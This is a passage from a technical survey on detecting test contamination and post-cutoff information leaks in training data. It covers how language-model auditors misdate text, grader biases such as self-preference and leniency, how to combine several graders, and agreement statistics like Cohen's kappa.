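Searching a corpus for test material is easier because the builder knows what to look for. *Wieszcz-XIX* sets aside some documents to test the models and measures what share of each document's five-word sequences also appears in the training text. On the first check, 51 of 2,944 test documents had an overlap of at least 90%, mostly because libraries had catalogued the same newspaper issue twice or scanned the same book. After three rounds, 180 documents had moved to the training side, and no remaining test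 document had an overlap of 50% or more. The method still misses a second edition with different spelling, since few of its five-word sequences would match exactly.

A language model can recognise such rewording. In 2023, Shuo Yang, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues introduced a two-stage search called the LLM decontaminator. For each test question, it first compares numerical representations to find the training passages closest in meaning. A strong model such as GPT-4 then judges whether any of them rewords the question. In two large training datasets, Yang and colleagues found matches for 8–18% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They also trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions. It scored about as well as GPT-4 on the original benchmarks, although a search for matching strings would not have flagged its training data.

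The first stage must still process the whole corpus, but the expensive model reads very little of it. With ten candidate passages for each HumanEval problem, the expensive model would make 1,640 comparisons, whereas an open-ended audit of TypewriterLM's corpus would need 27 million requests.

Language models can also screen test questions. TypewriterLM's developers used one to filter AlpacaEval, a general test of chatbots. It removed questions that a system with only historical knowledge could not be expected to answer, and kept 376 of 805. The filtering makes the test fairer to a historical model, but doesn't show whether any of the questions are in that model's training data.

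The two-stage search could also help find post-cutoff information. A builder could search TypewriterLM's corpus for passages close in meaning to each of the 1,168 later events in its recall test, then have a strong model read the best matches. With ten passages per event, that would take 11,680 comparisons. The search would find only leaks about events on the list, but it could run before training and wouldn't depend on how much the finished model can recall.

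## Mistakes models make when dating text

A model auditing a dataset for leaks has to identify a claim, work out when it became public, and compare that date with the information cutoff. Models make mistakes at all three steps, even when comparing the two dates.

### Comparing dates wrongly

In the Hugo Award trial described earlier, the *OracleProto* filter removed a page from September 2025 because it wrongly classified it as later than the 15 April 2026 cutoff. The paper doesn't explain the mistake, but the model may have compared the months and ignored the years.

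This was a false positive. The same mistake could also cause a false negative, if a page from April 2026 passed a September 2025 cutoff. How often the mistake leads to wrongful removals is unknown, because the *OracleProto* audit sampled only results that the filter had kept.

Ordinary software can prevent this error if the model outputs the date in a fixed format and a program compares it with the cutoff, as in the claim-by-claim audits described earlier. The model may still pick the wrong date, but a reviewer can see which one it used.

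### Later dates without later facts

In the Dijon example, Gemini 3 Flash found a post-cutoff date and treated general climate information as an observation from that month. Booking calendars and expiry dates could mislead an auditor in the same way.

Grok 4.1 Fast made a different mistake with the Ethiopia report when it took the date in a link's title as evidence about the report itself. Both errors are false positives. An auditor could also make the opposite mistake, a false negative, by passing a page headed "Forecast for 2025" without noticing that someone had since added the actual results.

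An audit prompt can require the model to quote the suspicious passage and classify it as reporting something observed, scheduled or typical before giving a verdict. The prompt can also include examples of clean text with late dates. Removing menus and links before the audit would prevent Grok's error, but this is safe only if they are also left out of the forecasting model's input. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* suggests a more powerful classifier, but its author, Kevin Murphy, decided against using one because of the cost.

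### One model checking another

Murphy used Gemini to filter search results during the forecasting test and Grok to audit all the saved results afterwards, including those Gemini had removed. The table covers 2,272 results for questions with a cutoff of 26 October 2025. The Dijon and Ethiopia pages had cutoffs in spring 2025, so they probably come from a different set.

| | Gemini kept it | Gemini removed it | Total |
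|---|---|---|---|
| Grok: clean | 1,354 | 577 | 1,931 |
| Grok: leak | 21 | 320 | 341 |
| Total | 1,375 | 897 | 2,272 |

If Grok's verdicts are correct, Gemini caught 320 of 341 leaks, a recall of 93.8%. It also removed 577 of 1,931 clean results, or 29.9%, so only 36% of the results it removed were leaks. The forecasting model saw the remaining 21 leaks, which made up 1.5% of the results it received and affected 14 of the 76 questions for which it searched the web. The paper's text gives 1,377 kept results, but the cells add up to 1,375.

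All these figures depend on Grok, and no human checked its verdicts. The two models agreed on 1,674 results (73.7%), with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.38, and disagreed on the other 598. If they were applying the same definition, exactly one of them was wrong in each disagreement. Together they therefore made at least 598 errors, and at least one model was wrong on 299 or more results, about 13% of the total.

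The table can't show which model made most of the errors. If Gemini did, it removed a lot of useful evidence. If Grok did, many of the 577 results it labeled clean were real leaks that Gemini had correctly removed.

Agreement can also hide errors, because the table would look the same if both models had missed some leaks. Suppose that 50 of the 1,354 results that both models passed contain leaks, and that Grok was right about everything else. The forecasting model would then have received 71 leaks (5.2% of its results) instead of 21, and Gemini's recall would be 82%.

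Murphy chose two different models to make shared errors less likely, but did not measure how independent their errors were. People could read the disagreements to see which model was right in each case. To find leaks that both models missed, they would also have to read a sample of the results that both passed.

### References without a date

A text can reveal when someone wrote it without giving a year. Suppose the cutoff is 1 January 2022 and a page contains one of these phrases:

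| Phrase | Type | Earliest possible date |
|---|---|---|
| "King Charles opened the hospital's new wing" | Office-holder | September 2022 |
| "Paste the error message into ChatGPT" | Product | November 2022 |
| "NATO's border with Russia in Finland" | Border | April 2023 |

None of the dates in the last column appears in the text, so the auditor has to supply them from its knowledge. A word list could catch "ChatGPT", but if it included "King Charles" it would also flag histories of the English Civil War. The auditor must work out from the context which Charles the sentence means and recall when he became king. If it can't recall the date, or doesn't connect it to the sentence, the result is a false negative.

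An instruction to judge only the supplied text, like the one in the *OracleProto* filter's prompt, makes this error more likely.

A model that knows when an event happened doesn't always use that date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly. The researchers told the model to answer as if its knowledge ended in the year of the event, or up to nine years earlier, and asked whether the event had occurred. The correct answer was always no. The model gave that answer 72.0% of the time on average, and only 67.3% when the cutoff was the year of the event.

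Success rose to 89.5% when the model first restated its cutoff and recalled relevant facts with their years. These figures don't apply directly to auditing, because an auditor doesn't have to pretend ignorance. Still, an auditor could easily list the people, products and countries on a page, with the date each took its present role or form, before giving a verdict.

Asking a model in general terms to reason step by step is a less reliable remedy. It raised Llama's success on the historical events to 82.2%, but it cut GPT-4o's success from 50.5% to 25.1% on another set of questions, about the indirect consequences of later events. Asai and colleagues suspect that open-ended reasoning brings up facts from after the cutoff.

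An auditor can also rely less on memory by comparing a claim with an old document. In the Wikipedia part of *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a judge model compares each claim with two versions of the relevant article, one from around the cutoff and the latest one. A claim counts as a leak if only the latest version supports it. The judge could catch a reference to Finland's NATO membership this way even if its own training data ended before Finland joined.

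The method produces a false positive when a fact was already public but the older article left it out, and a false negative when neither version mentions a later fact. Liu and colleagues checked model-written claims about known Wikipedia topics, but someone auditing ordinary web pages would first have to find the right article for each claim.

### Dating text by its style

Some passages name nothing that can be dated, which leaves only spelling, vocabulary and style. Raihan and Zampieri (2026), in *Temporal Text Classification with Large Language Models*, tested how well seven models could assign short passages to a period. They used three collections:

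- Colonia, Portuguese texts from the sixteenth to the early twentieth century, in five classes of 100 years
- CLMET, British texts from 1710 to 1920, in three classes of 70 years
- DTE, British magazine texts from 1700 to 2010, in about four classes

They compared the models with a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that here relied on word frequencies. The scores are macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each period. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), and a perfect score is 1.

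| Collection | Passage length | Older classifier | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonia | 10 tokens | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Colonia | 100 tokens | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| CLMET | 10 tokens | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| CLMET | 100 tokens | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| DTE | 10 tokens | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| DTE | 100 tokens | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

GPT-4o did much better than the older classifier with 100 tokens and five examples, but worse on both English collections with 10 tokens. This matters for an audit because a modern heading or caption in an old book may be that short. The four small open models scored between 0.22 and 0.53 with 100 tokens and five examples. Further training on the same collections raised their scores to between 0.61 and 0.78.

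Even the best scores are weak evidence that a model can find leaks. A class that covers the whole twentieth century gives texts from 1925 and 1985 the same label, so a model could score perfectly and still be unable to enforce a 1930 cutoff. CLMET contains nothing written after 1920. Each passage also comes from a single period, whereas an auditor may have to notice two modern sentences in a page of old prose.

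The models may also have recognised some passages instead of working out their dates. One of the sample prompts contains the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, which any large model has probably seen many times with its date. Raihan and Zampieri acknowledge that some of the texts may have been in the models' training data. The tested models are from 2024, so current ones may do better, but they have probably seen these texts too.

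Judging by style can make a text seem older or newer than it is. A nineteenth-century book reprinted with modern spelling may look too recent, and a modern introduction in formal prose may look old enough to predate the cutoff. Style is more useful for finding a whole volume that is a century out of place, because the auditor can combine its verdicts on many long passages.

### Events after the auditor's own training cutoff

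An auditor's knowledge ends at its own training cutoff, which may fall before or after the information cutoff. This affects which errors are likely.

| When the fact became public | Correct verdict | In the auditor's training data? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before both cutoffs | Clean | Probably | Ordinary mistakes |
| After the information cutoff, before the training cutoff | Leak | Probably | Ordinary mistakes |
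| After the training cutoff, before the information cutoff | Clean | No | False positive, if the auditor assumes that unfamiliar news is too late |
| After both cutoffs | Leak | No | False negative, if the text gives no date |

Anyone auditing a corpus that should end in 1930 can mostly ignore the last two rows, because the model used for the audit will normally be a modern one whose training data extends far beyond that year. Those rows matter a great deal in forecasting tests, which often use recent questions so that the forecasting model can't remember the outcomes.

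In Murphy's audit, Gemini's stated training cutoff was January 2025 and Grok's was May 2025, while the information cutoff was 26 October. Neither model's training data is likely to have covered events in November, so both models could have let through the same undated reference to one. Gemini's training data also lacked about nine months of permitted news. This gap may explain some of Gemini's 577 disputed removals, but the audit didn't test for it.

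The same problem may also explain a result in El Lahib and colleagues. Their auditor, gpt-oss-120b, flagged a smaller share of pages for recent questions than for older ones, perhaps because the pages had less time to change. But the model also could not have learned in training about any event after the 2025 questions opened. If it missed undated references to those events, the rate would also be lower. Comparing its verdicts with human labels for each year would help separate the two explanations.

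A model may also reject recent events as false. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. The model had training data only up to 2024 and no internet access. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, it refused to accept that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery. It accepted the date once it could go online. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a LessWrong post, describes a similar case. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI, the summary of its reasoning described the text as a "purely fictional scenario".

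Those are anecdotes about one model, but a larger test found similar errors. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) used news from 2026, after checking that their models had no information about any of 20 dated events from that year. When asked whether a passage was fabricated, the models answered yes for nearly half of the genuine news.

If an auditing model mistakes a true report for fiction, it may not count the report as later information, producing a false negative. Nobody in these examples asked the model to look for leaks, so we don't know how often this happens in audits. Research on grading gives another reason for concern. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that model graders often fail to follow a supplied reference answer when it conflicts with what they learned in training. In *Task Matters* (2025), GPT-4o refused to mark an answer correct although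 it matched the supplied text, because the text contradicted the model's own knowledge. The newer GPT-5.2 showed the steepest decline under such conflicts.

By analogy, a model whose training data names one prime minister might mark a successor's name as an error. But *Judging Against the Reference* cautions that its findings don't establish the same failure in other tasks, such as fact-checking.

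A prompt can include today's date, a warning that the text may describe real events the auditor has never encountered, and an instruction to date claims without judging whether they are true, but it is uncertain how well this works. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked a model for the year and also had it continue phrases such as "In 2024 there" to see when it switched from "was" to "is" or "will". Giving a different year in the prompt changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by the verbs in only 1.7%. An auditor might therefore repeat the right date and still treat recent events as if they hadn't happened yet.

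A more dependable remedy is to audit with a model that has a later training cutoff, if one is available. Researchers can test a candidate model on events from the period they want to audit. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes such a check, made for a different purpose. The check prompted GPT-4o mini for the year of each of 20 events and any specific facts it could recall. The model had reliable knowledge of 12 events but not of the other 8, which included the 2024 Paris Olympics. Asking for facts is important because, as the earlier GPT-5 experiment showed, a model's description of its own knowledge can be wrong.

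### The same model as auditor and forecaster

A forecasting model needs a training cutoff before the events it predicts, while an auditing model benefits from a cutoff after them, so a single model can't meet both requirements. Using one model for both jobs also makes it harder to notice misread pages.

El Lahib and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as both auditor and forecaster, and they list among their study's limitations that it could misread a page the same way in both roles. Suppose a page reports that the Karlsund Bridge passed its final inspection, and the model takes this to mean that the bridge has opened. It gives the page a 4 instead of a 3 when auditing. The same mistake then makes it almost certain, when forecasting from that page, that the bridge will open in time, and it turns out to be right. The improved forecast seems to confirm that the page revealed the answer.

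A leak can escape notice when the same model audits the pages and makes the forecasts. Suppose the model overlooks a column of traffic figures that shows cars already crossing the bridge. It puts the page in the clean group, then overlooks the figures again when forecasting, so its score doesn't improve and the group appears to be clean. In the experiment, the supposedly clean pages made almost no difference to the average score. That result is plausible for clean pages, but it could also come from leaks that this model couldn't recognise in either role and a better reader might have used.

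Shared misreadings can therefore hide both false positives and false negatives. They may not affect every page, because the auditor, unlike the forecaster, also received the resolved answer and a detailed rubric. El Lahib and colleagues recommend that future audits use different models as judges. Researchers could also have two models each label the pages, then have each model make forecasts from both sets of labels. If the pages that one model labels as leaks improve both models' forecasts equally, a misreading peculiar to the first model is unlikely to explain the gain.

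## Biases found in model graders

A model grader is biased when its errors tend to go in the same direction. Suppose a page deserves a 2 on the severity scale and a model grades it five times. Scores of 1, 3, 2, 1 and 3 are inconsistent but average 2, while five scores of 1 are consistent but too low. Averaging more runs helps with inconsistency but doesn't remove bias.

With yes-or-no verdicts, even random errors may not cancel out. When leaks are rare, an auditor that is equally likely to err on any chunk will produce far more false positives than false negatives, so it will report too many leaks.

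Most research on grader bias concerns models that grade chatbot answers, often by comparing two of them. Some of the biases found in that setting can't arise in the same form when an auditor reads a single chunk.

### Different verdicts on repeated runs

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) gave three open models the same grading tasks three times, with the same prompt and settings. One task was to judge whether a summary is factually consistent with its source article. This resembles a leak audit because the grader reads a text and gives a yes-or-no verdict. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured each model's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as good.

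| Model | Agreement with itself | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Accuracy here is the average of a model's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing scores 50%. With sampling off, a model picks the most likely next token each time and repeats its verdict, including when it is wrong. Accuracy was slightly lower with this setting than in an average single run with sampling on.

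A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by only 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Qwen's accuracy rose from 79.4% to 80.6%. If its errors had been independent from run to run, the vote would have raised it to about 89%, so most of the mistakes must have recurred on the same summaries.

Verdicts were less stable when the models chose between two chatbot conversations. Qwen, the most consistent of the three models, gave the same verdict in all three runs for 61.3% of the comparisons.

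This inconsistency can change the verdict on a single chunk. In El Lahib and colleagues' audit, a page on the border between a score of 2 and 3 could count as a major leak in one run and not in the next. Rerunning a few hundred chunks is an easy way to find out how often that happens.

### Order and length

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Researchers test for it by asking a grader to compare two answers, then swapping them and asking again. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,120 pairs of answers. After the swap, Llama 3 8B contradicted its first verdict on 76.2% of pairs, Qwen3 4B on 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%. Those are small models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were also inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, in which one model had written all the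 answers and their quality was similar. People also contradicted themselves on about a third of pairs from complex tasks.

These rates include some verdicts that would have changed anyway on a second run. A measure less affected by this is the gap between the first answer's share of wins and 50% when each pair is shown in both orders. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports gaps of 0.2 to 19.2 percentage points across 21 models. Two of the models showed strong bias even though they almost never changed their verdicts when a comparison was repeated.

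An auditor that reads a single chunk isn't choosing between two answers, so it can't favour one for its position, but the order of its examples and answer options may still affect its verdict. El Lahib and colleagues list their scores and examples in order from 0 to 4. *TEMPO* sends up to 80 claims in one request, and a claim might get a different date if it is listed 70th rather than first. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, shuffled the answer options for each item to guard against such effects.

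To measure the effect of order in an audit, a researcher can rerun the same chunks twice, once with the order reversed and once with it unchanged. If 8% of verdicts change in the reversed run and 6% change in the unchanged run, order accounts for only about 2 percentage points.

Feng and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to graders applying different standards to different pairs of answers. When the model first wrote a rubric for the question, it contradicted itself 16.1% less often after the two answers were swapped. A leak audit already has a fixed rubric, which should help in the same way if it covers the case being judged.

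Length bias is a tendency to prefer longer answers regardless of their quality. It was a serious concern in 2023, but in the 21-model study the correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every model. That study compared pairs of answers, so its result doesn't apply directly to an auditor that reads chunks of different lengths.

Longer chunks give an auditor more chances to flag clean text by mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of clean 200-word passages, and a 2,000-word page gives it ten such chances, it will wrongly flag about 10% of clean 2,000-word pages. Longer pages also have more room for real leaks, so a higher flag rate on them doesn't by itself indicate an error. Adding clean pre-cutoff text to a page that people have already checked would separate false flags from real leaks, because it makes the page longer without changing the correct verdict.

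### Preference for a model's own writing

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from other sources. A model's answers may be better than the alternatives, so counting how often it votes for them doesn't measure self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a reference judgement of quality from the score a model gives its own answers. If a model gives its answers an average of 8 out of 10 and the reference judgement is 7, its self-preference is 1.

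Difficulty can also make a model seem biased. A model that failed to solve a mathematics problem may be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one, so it will sometimes vote for its own wrong solution by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this. They took questions on which the grader's own answer was worse than a reference answer and recorded the probability that it voted for its own. Then they replaced its answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and asked again. The measure of self-preference is

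Δs = s(own answer) − s(other model's answer)

where s is the probability that the grader votes for the inferior answer. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. The results varied a lot between models, as these examples show.

| Grader | Task | Vote for own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice exam questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
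| Qwen2.5 72B | Multiple-choice exam questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple-choice exam questions | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

GPT-4 was less likely to vote for a worse summary if it had written that summary itself than if another model had. But Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 kept a large preference for their own output that difficulty doesn't explain. All of these models are now old, and for subjective tasks such as summaries, the researchers used other models to judge which answer was worse.

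A model grader's scores can depend more on who it is told wrote something than on who actually wrote it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written answers, so that writing style could not reveal the source. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. With labels, graders gave higher scores to selections marked as their own and lower scores to equally good ones marked as another's, whatever the true source.

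Other evidence suggests that model graders still favour their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found this bias in graders that mark answers against a rubric, and it was stronger when a grader recognised an answer as its own. According to earlier work reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), graders can also favour answers from models in their own family.

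A model auditing old books or ordinary web pages will rarely encounter text it wrote, but it may when auditing instruction data or the reasons behind a forecast. None of these studies measured whether a model overlooks more leaks in its own text. Using a different model to audit such text is still safer, because of the shared misreadings described earlier. Removing the author's name from the prompt has no downside and avoids the labelling effect.

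### Grading scale and prompt wording

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and twelve graduate students grade 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. All graders could give fractional scores, so the scales differed only in range.

They measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when one grader always scores higher or lower than the other. If people give three pages scores of 2, 3 and 4 and a model gives them 3, 4 and 5, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the intraclass correlation is 0.67.

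Overall, the models' scores agreed best with the students' on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale, although the best scale varied with the task. The researchers also converted each model's scores to a common range to check whether it graded the same item consistently across all three scales. Scores were consistent for fairly objective tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but much less so for rating the quality of summaries and chatbot answers.

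The choice of scale probably affects a model's severity scores more than its verdicts on whether a page contains a later fact, because judging how much a fact would help a forecaster is more subjective. A threshold of 3 on a 0–4 scale corresponds arithmetically to 7.5 on a 0–10 scale, but a model may not put the same pages above both. Two audits that use different scales need a shared set of human labels before their rates of major leaks can be compared.

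A single sentence in the prompt can also shift verdicts in one direction. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether suggested improvements to a website's interface were useful. Three experts also judged 43 of the suggestions. Of those the experts found useless, the model called 43% useful.

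When the researchers added one sentence encouraging conservative judgements to the model's instructions, which otherwise matched the experts', Cohen's kappa between the model and the experts' majority rose from 0.40 to 0.48. On 43 items that is a small change, roughly two verdicts if useful and useless suggestions were about equally common. Switching to GPT-5.5 raised kappa more, to 0.591. The experts averaged 0.724 with one another after discussing their disagreements.

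In a leak audit, a model told to "be conservative" could flag only pages it is sure contain leaks, or pass only pages it is sure are clean. The prompt has to specify which error to avoid, for example by telling the model not to flag a page unless it can quote a fact from after the cutoff.

### Agreeableness

GPT-5.4 was too lenient with the suggestions. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured the same tendency, which it called agreeableness, in 14 models. Each model wrote comments on 366 faulty Python programs to help the high-school students who had written them fix their mistakes. Each model then marked all the comments, including its own, as valid or invalid. Human experts marked the comments from six of the models.

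Most of the graders recognised over 96% of the valid comments but fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Overall accuracy hides this, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A grader that recognises 96% of valid comments and 25% of invalid ones is still right about 91% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments (53.5%) but recognised the fewest valid ones (83.8%). This suggests that part of the bias comes from how strictly a model judges, which a prompt might change. A better auditor would have to reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

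Leniency doesn't depend on a comparison, so it can affect a verdict on a single chunk. In a leak audit, an agreeable model might accept a page as clean and miss a leak. But it might flag too much if the prompt casts it as a contamination auditor, because that role suggests there is contamination to find. Human labels for both flagged and passed chunks would show which happens.

### Votes, vetoes and corrections

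Jain and colleagues tried several ways of combining the 14 graders' verdicts to estimate what share of each model's comments were valid, then compared the estimates with the human labels. The error is the gap between the estimated and the true share, in percentage points.

| Method | Worst-case error | Use of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single grader | 17.6 | None |
| Majority vote | 14.8 | None |
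| Majority vote, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 | None |
| Veto by 4 of 14, after repair | 2.8 | To choose the number 4 |
| Fitted correction | 1.2 | Five labelled sets |

The worst error by a single grader came from being too strict. It judged 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments valid, while people had judged 92.8% valid.

The majority vote's 14.8-point error came largely from missing verdicts. About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, often because a grader had returned the wrong JSON fields or misquoted the comment it was judging. A comment needed eight "valid" votes to pass, so a missing verdict had the same effect as a vote against. When the researchers matched up the misquoted comments and standardised the labels, they cut the missing share to 3.5% and the error to 4.8 points. Anyone who combines several leak auditors also has to decide how to treat missing verdicts. The *OracleProto*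 filter treats them as leaks.

Under the veto rule, a comment counts as invalid if at least four graders mark it invalid, however many disagree. Missing verdicts hardly affect this rule. It identified 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, and still correctly classified 95.5% of the valid ones.

An estimated share can be nearly right even when many individual verdicts are wrong. If 75 of 1,000 comments are invalid, the veto at those rates rejects about 23 of them and about 42 valid comments, 65 in total. The resulting estimate of 6.5% is close to the true 7.5%, but only 36% of the rejected comments are invalid, and the veto misses 52 invalid ones. The rule would therefore work tolerably for estimating a leakage rate but badly for cleaning a corpus.

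The fitted correction starts from each grader's error rates. If a share g of comments is valid, and a grader recognises a share v⁺ of valid comments and v⁻ of invalid ones, the share it will mark as valid is

P = g × v⁺ + (1 − g) × (1 − v⁻)

If 92.5% of the comments in a set are valid (g = 0.925), a grader that accepts 96% of the valid ones (v⁺ = 0.96) and rejects 25% of the invalid ones (v⁻ = 0.25) will mark a share P = 0.888 + 0.056 = 0.944 as valid, which is about 2 points too high. Fourteen graders and 14 sets of comments give 196 such equations with 42 unknown values. A program searches for the values that fit best, and the human-labelled sets keep it from settling on values that reproduce the graders' bias.

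Without any human labels, the method's error was 15.8 points. With one labelled set it did about as well as the veto, and with five its error fell to 1.2 points. Comparing that with the veto's 2.8 makes the method look better than it should. Each of the six labelled sets served in turn as the test set, and 1.2 appears to be the average of those six errors, whereas 2.8 is the largest of six.

The correction also assumes that a grader's error rates stay the same from one set to the next, which is risky when the grader is looking for leaks. It might catch nearly every headline with a post-cutoff date but miss most undated references to a new office-holder, so error rates measured on news pages may not hold for old books.

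### Graders that make the same mistakes

Voting works well when graders err independently. If three graders are each wrong on 20% of chunks and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 10.4%. But suppose all three are wrong on the same 15% of chunks, and their remaining errors are independent. Each grader is still wrong on 20% overall, but the majority is now wrong on about 16%, and adding more graders that share those errors would not bring that below 15%.

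The Singapore data contain many such shared errors. All 14 graders missed the same 26% of the invalid comments, and no voting rule can catch these because no grader objected to them. If each grader had independently caught a quarter of the invalid comments, only about 2% would have been missed by all 14. Even if each had caught only 15%, that share would have been about 10%. Rejecting a comment after a single objection would catch up to 74% of the invalid ones, but it could also reject as many as 42% of the valid ones, because every grader gave the correct verdict on only about 58% of those.

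*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* used two auditors, Gemini and Grok, which raises a similar choice. Dropping only the search results that both flagged would have removed 320 of the 2,272, while dropping every result that either flagged would have removed 918.

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without explanation. All five applied the same rubrics to 5,003 items that people had already judged.

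The language models' verdicts matched the wrong answer of a decision model called Jev 96.0% of the time on the errors about which Jev was most confident, compared with 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The companies' more expensive models made the same errors too.

On criteria with several levels, the graders also agreed more with one another than with people. The measure of agreement was a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Across seven sets of items, average agreement among Jev and the language models ranged from 0.38 to 0.70, while their agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.18 to 0.53. Some of this gap may come from errors in the labels, or from people's rating habits that weren't in the rubric. Either way, agreement between models is weak evidence that they are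 right.

Shared errors also limit what a second, stronger model can correct. When Rao and Callison-Burch passed the decision models' uncertain verdicts to a language model, accuracy rose at most 2.7 points above the best single grader, even though they chose the best threshold using the human labels.

The two-stage corpus audit described earlier depends on the same kind of correction. In its narrow version, the cheap model wrongly flagged 537,300 clean chunks. At the assumed rate of 5%, the stronger model would wrongly confirm 26,865 of them. If it repeated half of the cheap model's mistakes instead, the builder would discard 268,650 clean chunks. Having people label a few hundred of the chunks that both models flagged would show which figure is closer.

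## Measuring agreement with human auditors

Researchers check how often a language model errs as an auditor by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a sample. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which both give the same verdict, but it can badly mislead when leaks are rare. Suppose people read 1,000 chunks and find leaks in 50. A program that labels every chunk "clean" agrees with them on 95% of the chunks but finds no leaks.

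An auditor that caught 40 of the 50 leaks and wrongly flagged 19 of the 950 clean chunks would agree with the human labels on 971 chunks, or 97.1%. Its recall would be 80%, compared with zero for the program, but their raw agreement would differ by only about two percentage points.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

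κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random while keeping their own rates of "leak" and "clean". The denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance, so kappa is the fraction of that improvement the raters achieved. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number.

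The program that always answers "clean" has a rate of 0% for leaks and 100% for clean chunks:

pₑ = 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95

κ = (0.95 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0

The useful auditor flags 59 of the 1,000 chunks, or 5.9%:

pₑ = 0.05 × 0.059 + 0.95 × 0.941 = 0.897

κ = (0.971 − 0.897) / (1 − 0.897) = 0.72

Many papers describe kappa values with a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, which labels 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch called its boundaries arbitrary, and the same auditor's kappa can fall in different bands depending on how common leaks are.

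### How prevalence changes the score

The next table keeps the useful auditor's error rates fixed (it catches 80% of leaks and passes 98% of clean chunks) and changes only the prevalence. It includes F1, the combination of precision and recall described earlier, which can also be calculated directly from the counts:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of leaks caught, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of false negatives. At 5% prevalence, the score is 80 / (80 + 19 + 10) = 0.73. Clean chunks that the auditor correctly passes don't enter the formula, so having many easy cases can't raise the score. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks caught and the share of clean chunks passed.

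| Chunks with a leak | Raw agreement | Kappa | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.0% | 0.78 | 98% | 0.88 | 89% |
| 5% | 97.1% | 0.72 | 68% | 0.73 | 89% |
| 1% | 97.8% | 0.41 | 29% | 0.42 | 89% |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 0.07 | 4% | 0.07 | 89% |

As leaks become rarer, raw agreement rises but kappa falls sharply. This happens because chance agreement approaches 100%, and disagreements from false positives take up most of the small gap between chance and perfect agreement.

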